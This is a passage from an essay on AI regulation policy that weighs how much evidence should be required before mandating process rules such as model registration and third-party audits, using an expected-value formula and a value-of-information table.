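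Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. Their main argument depends on a distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, and a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, report incidents or hire independent assessors. Casper and colleagues consider a lack of evidence a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

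The two groups therefore agree on much of what governments need to find out. They differ more on whether to require developers to provide that information, and audits are a hard case for both. A law that requires an audit and a report is a process rule unless a failed audit blocks a release, which makes the rule substantive. Casper and colleagues argue that process rules usually impose a light burden. Their argument is convincing for registering a model, but less so for an audit that costs $1 million or more and delays a launch.

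Requiring audits also doesn't automatically show whether they work, because a law that covers every developer at once leaves no unaudited group for comparison. Introducing deeper audits by lottery would provide a comparison group.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses a broader standard of evidence that includes modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harm. By that standard, replayed incidents and repaired flaws could help justify a law even if not enough disasters had been recorded yet.

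How much proof is enough also depends on the costs of being wrong. An audit is worth its price if:

risk of serious harm × share of that risk the audit removes × size of the harm > cost of the audit

An audit that costs $1 million pays for itself if it lowers the risk of a $1 billion harm by 0.1 percentage points. If the usual risk is 1%, that is a reduction of one-tenth. Detecting such a small effect from serious incidents would take about 148,000 releases in each group, so demanding direct proof before requiring the audit would in practice mean never requiring it, even if it were worthwhile.

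Suppose instead that a legislator sees a 50% chance that a $1 million audit halves the harm and a 50% chance that it does nothing. The table shows the expected gain from requiring the audit now and how much more the legislator could expect to gain by finding out first, at no cost and without delay, whether audits work.

| Expected harm per release without an audit | Gain from requiring an audit now | Extra gain from knowing whether audits work |
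| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | −$0.75 million | None |
| $3 million | −$0.25 million | $0.25 million |
| $10 million | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |

In the first row, the audit costs more than it could save, so neither the audit nor a study of it is worth paying for. In the second, the legislator should wait to require audits but pay for research, because the audit would be worthwhile if it worked. In the third, the legislator should require audits now and still study them, because the money has an even chance of being wasted.

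The $10 million in the third row could come from a 1% risk of a $1 billion disaster. At 95 releases a year, each year of waiting for proof would then have an expected cost of about $140 million. A trial that counted only such disasters would last for decades, so researchers would have to use surrogates or study smaller products.
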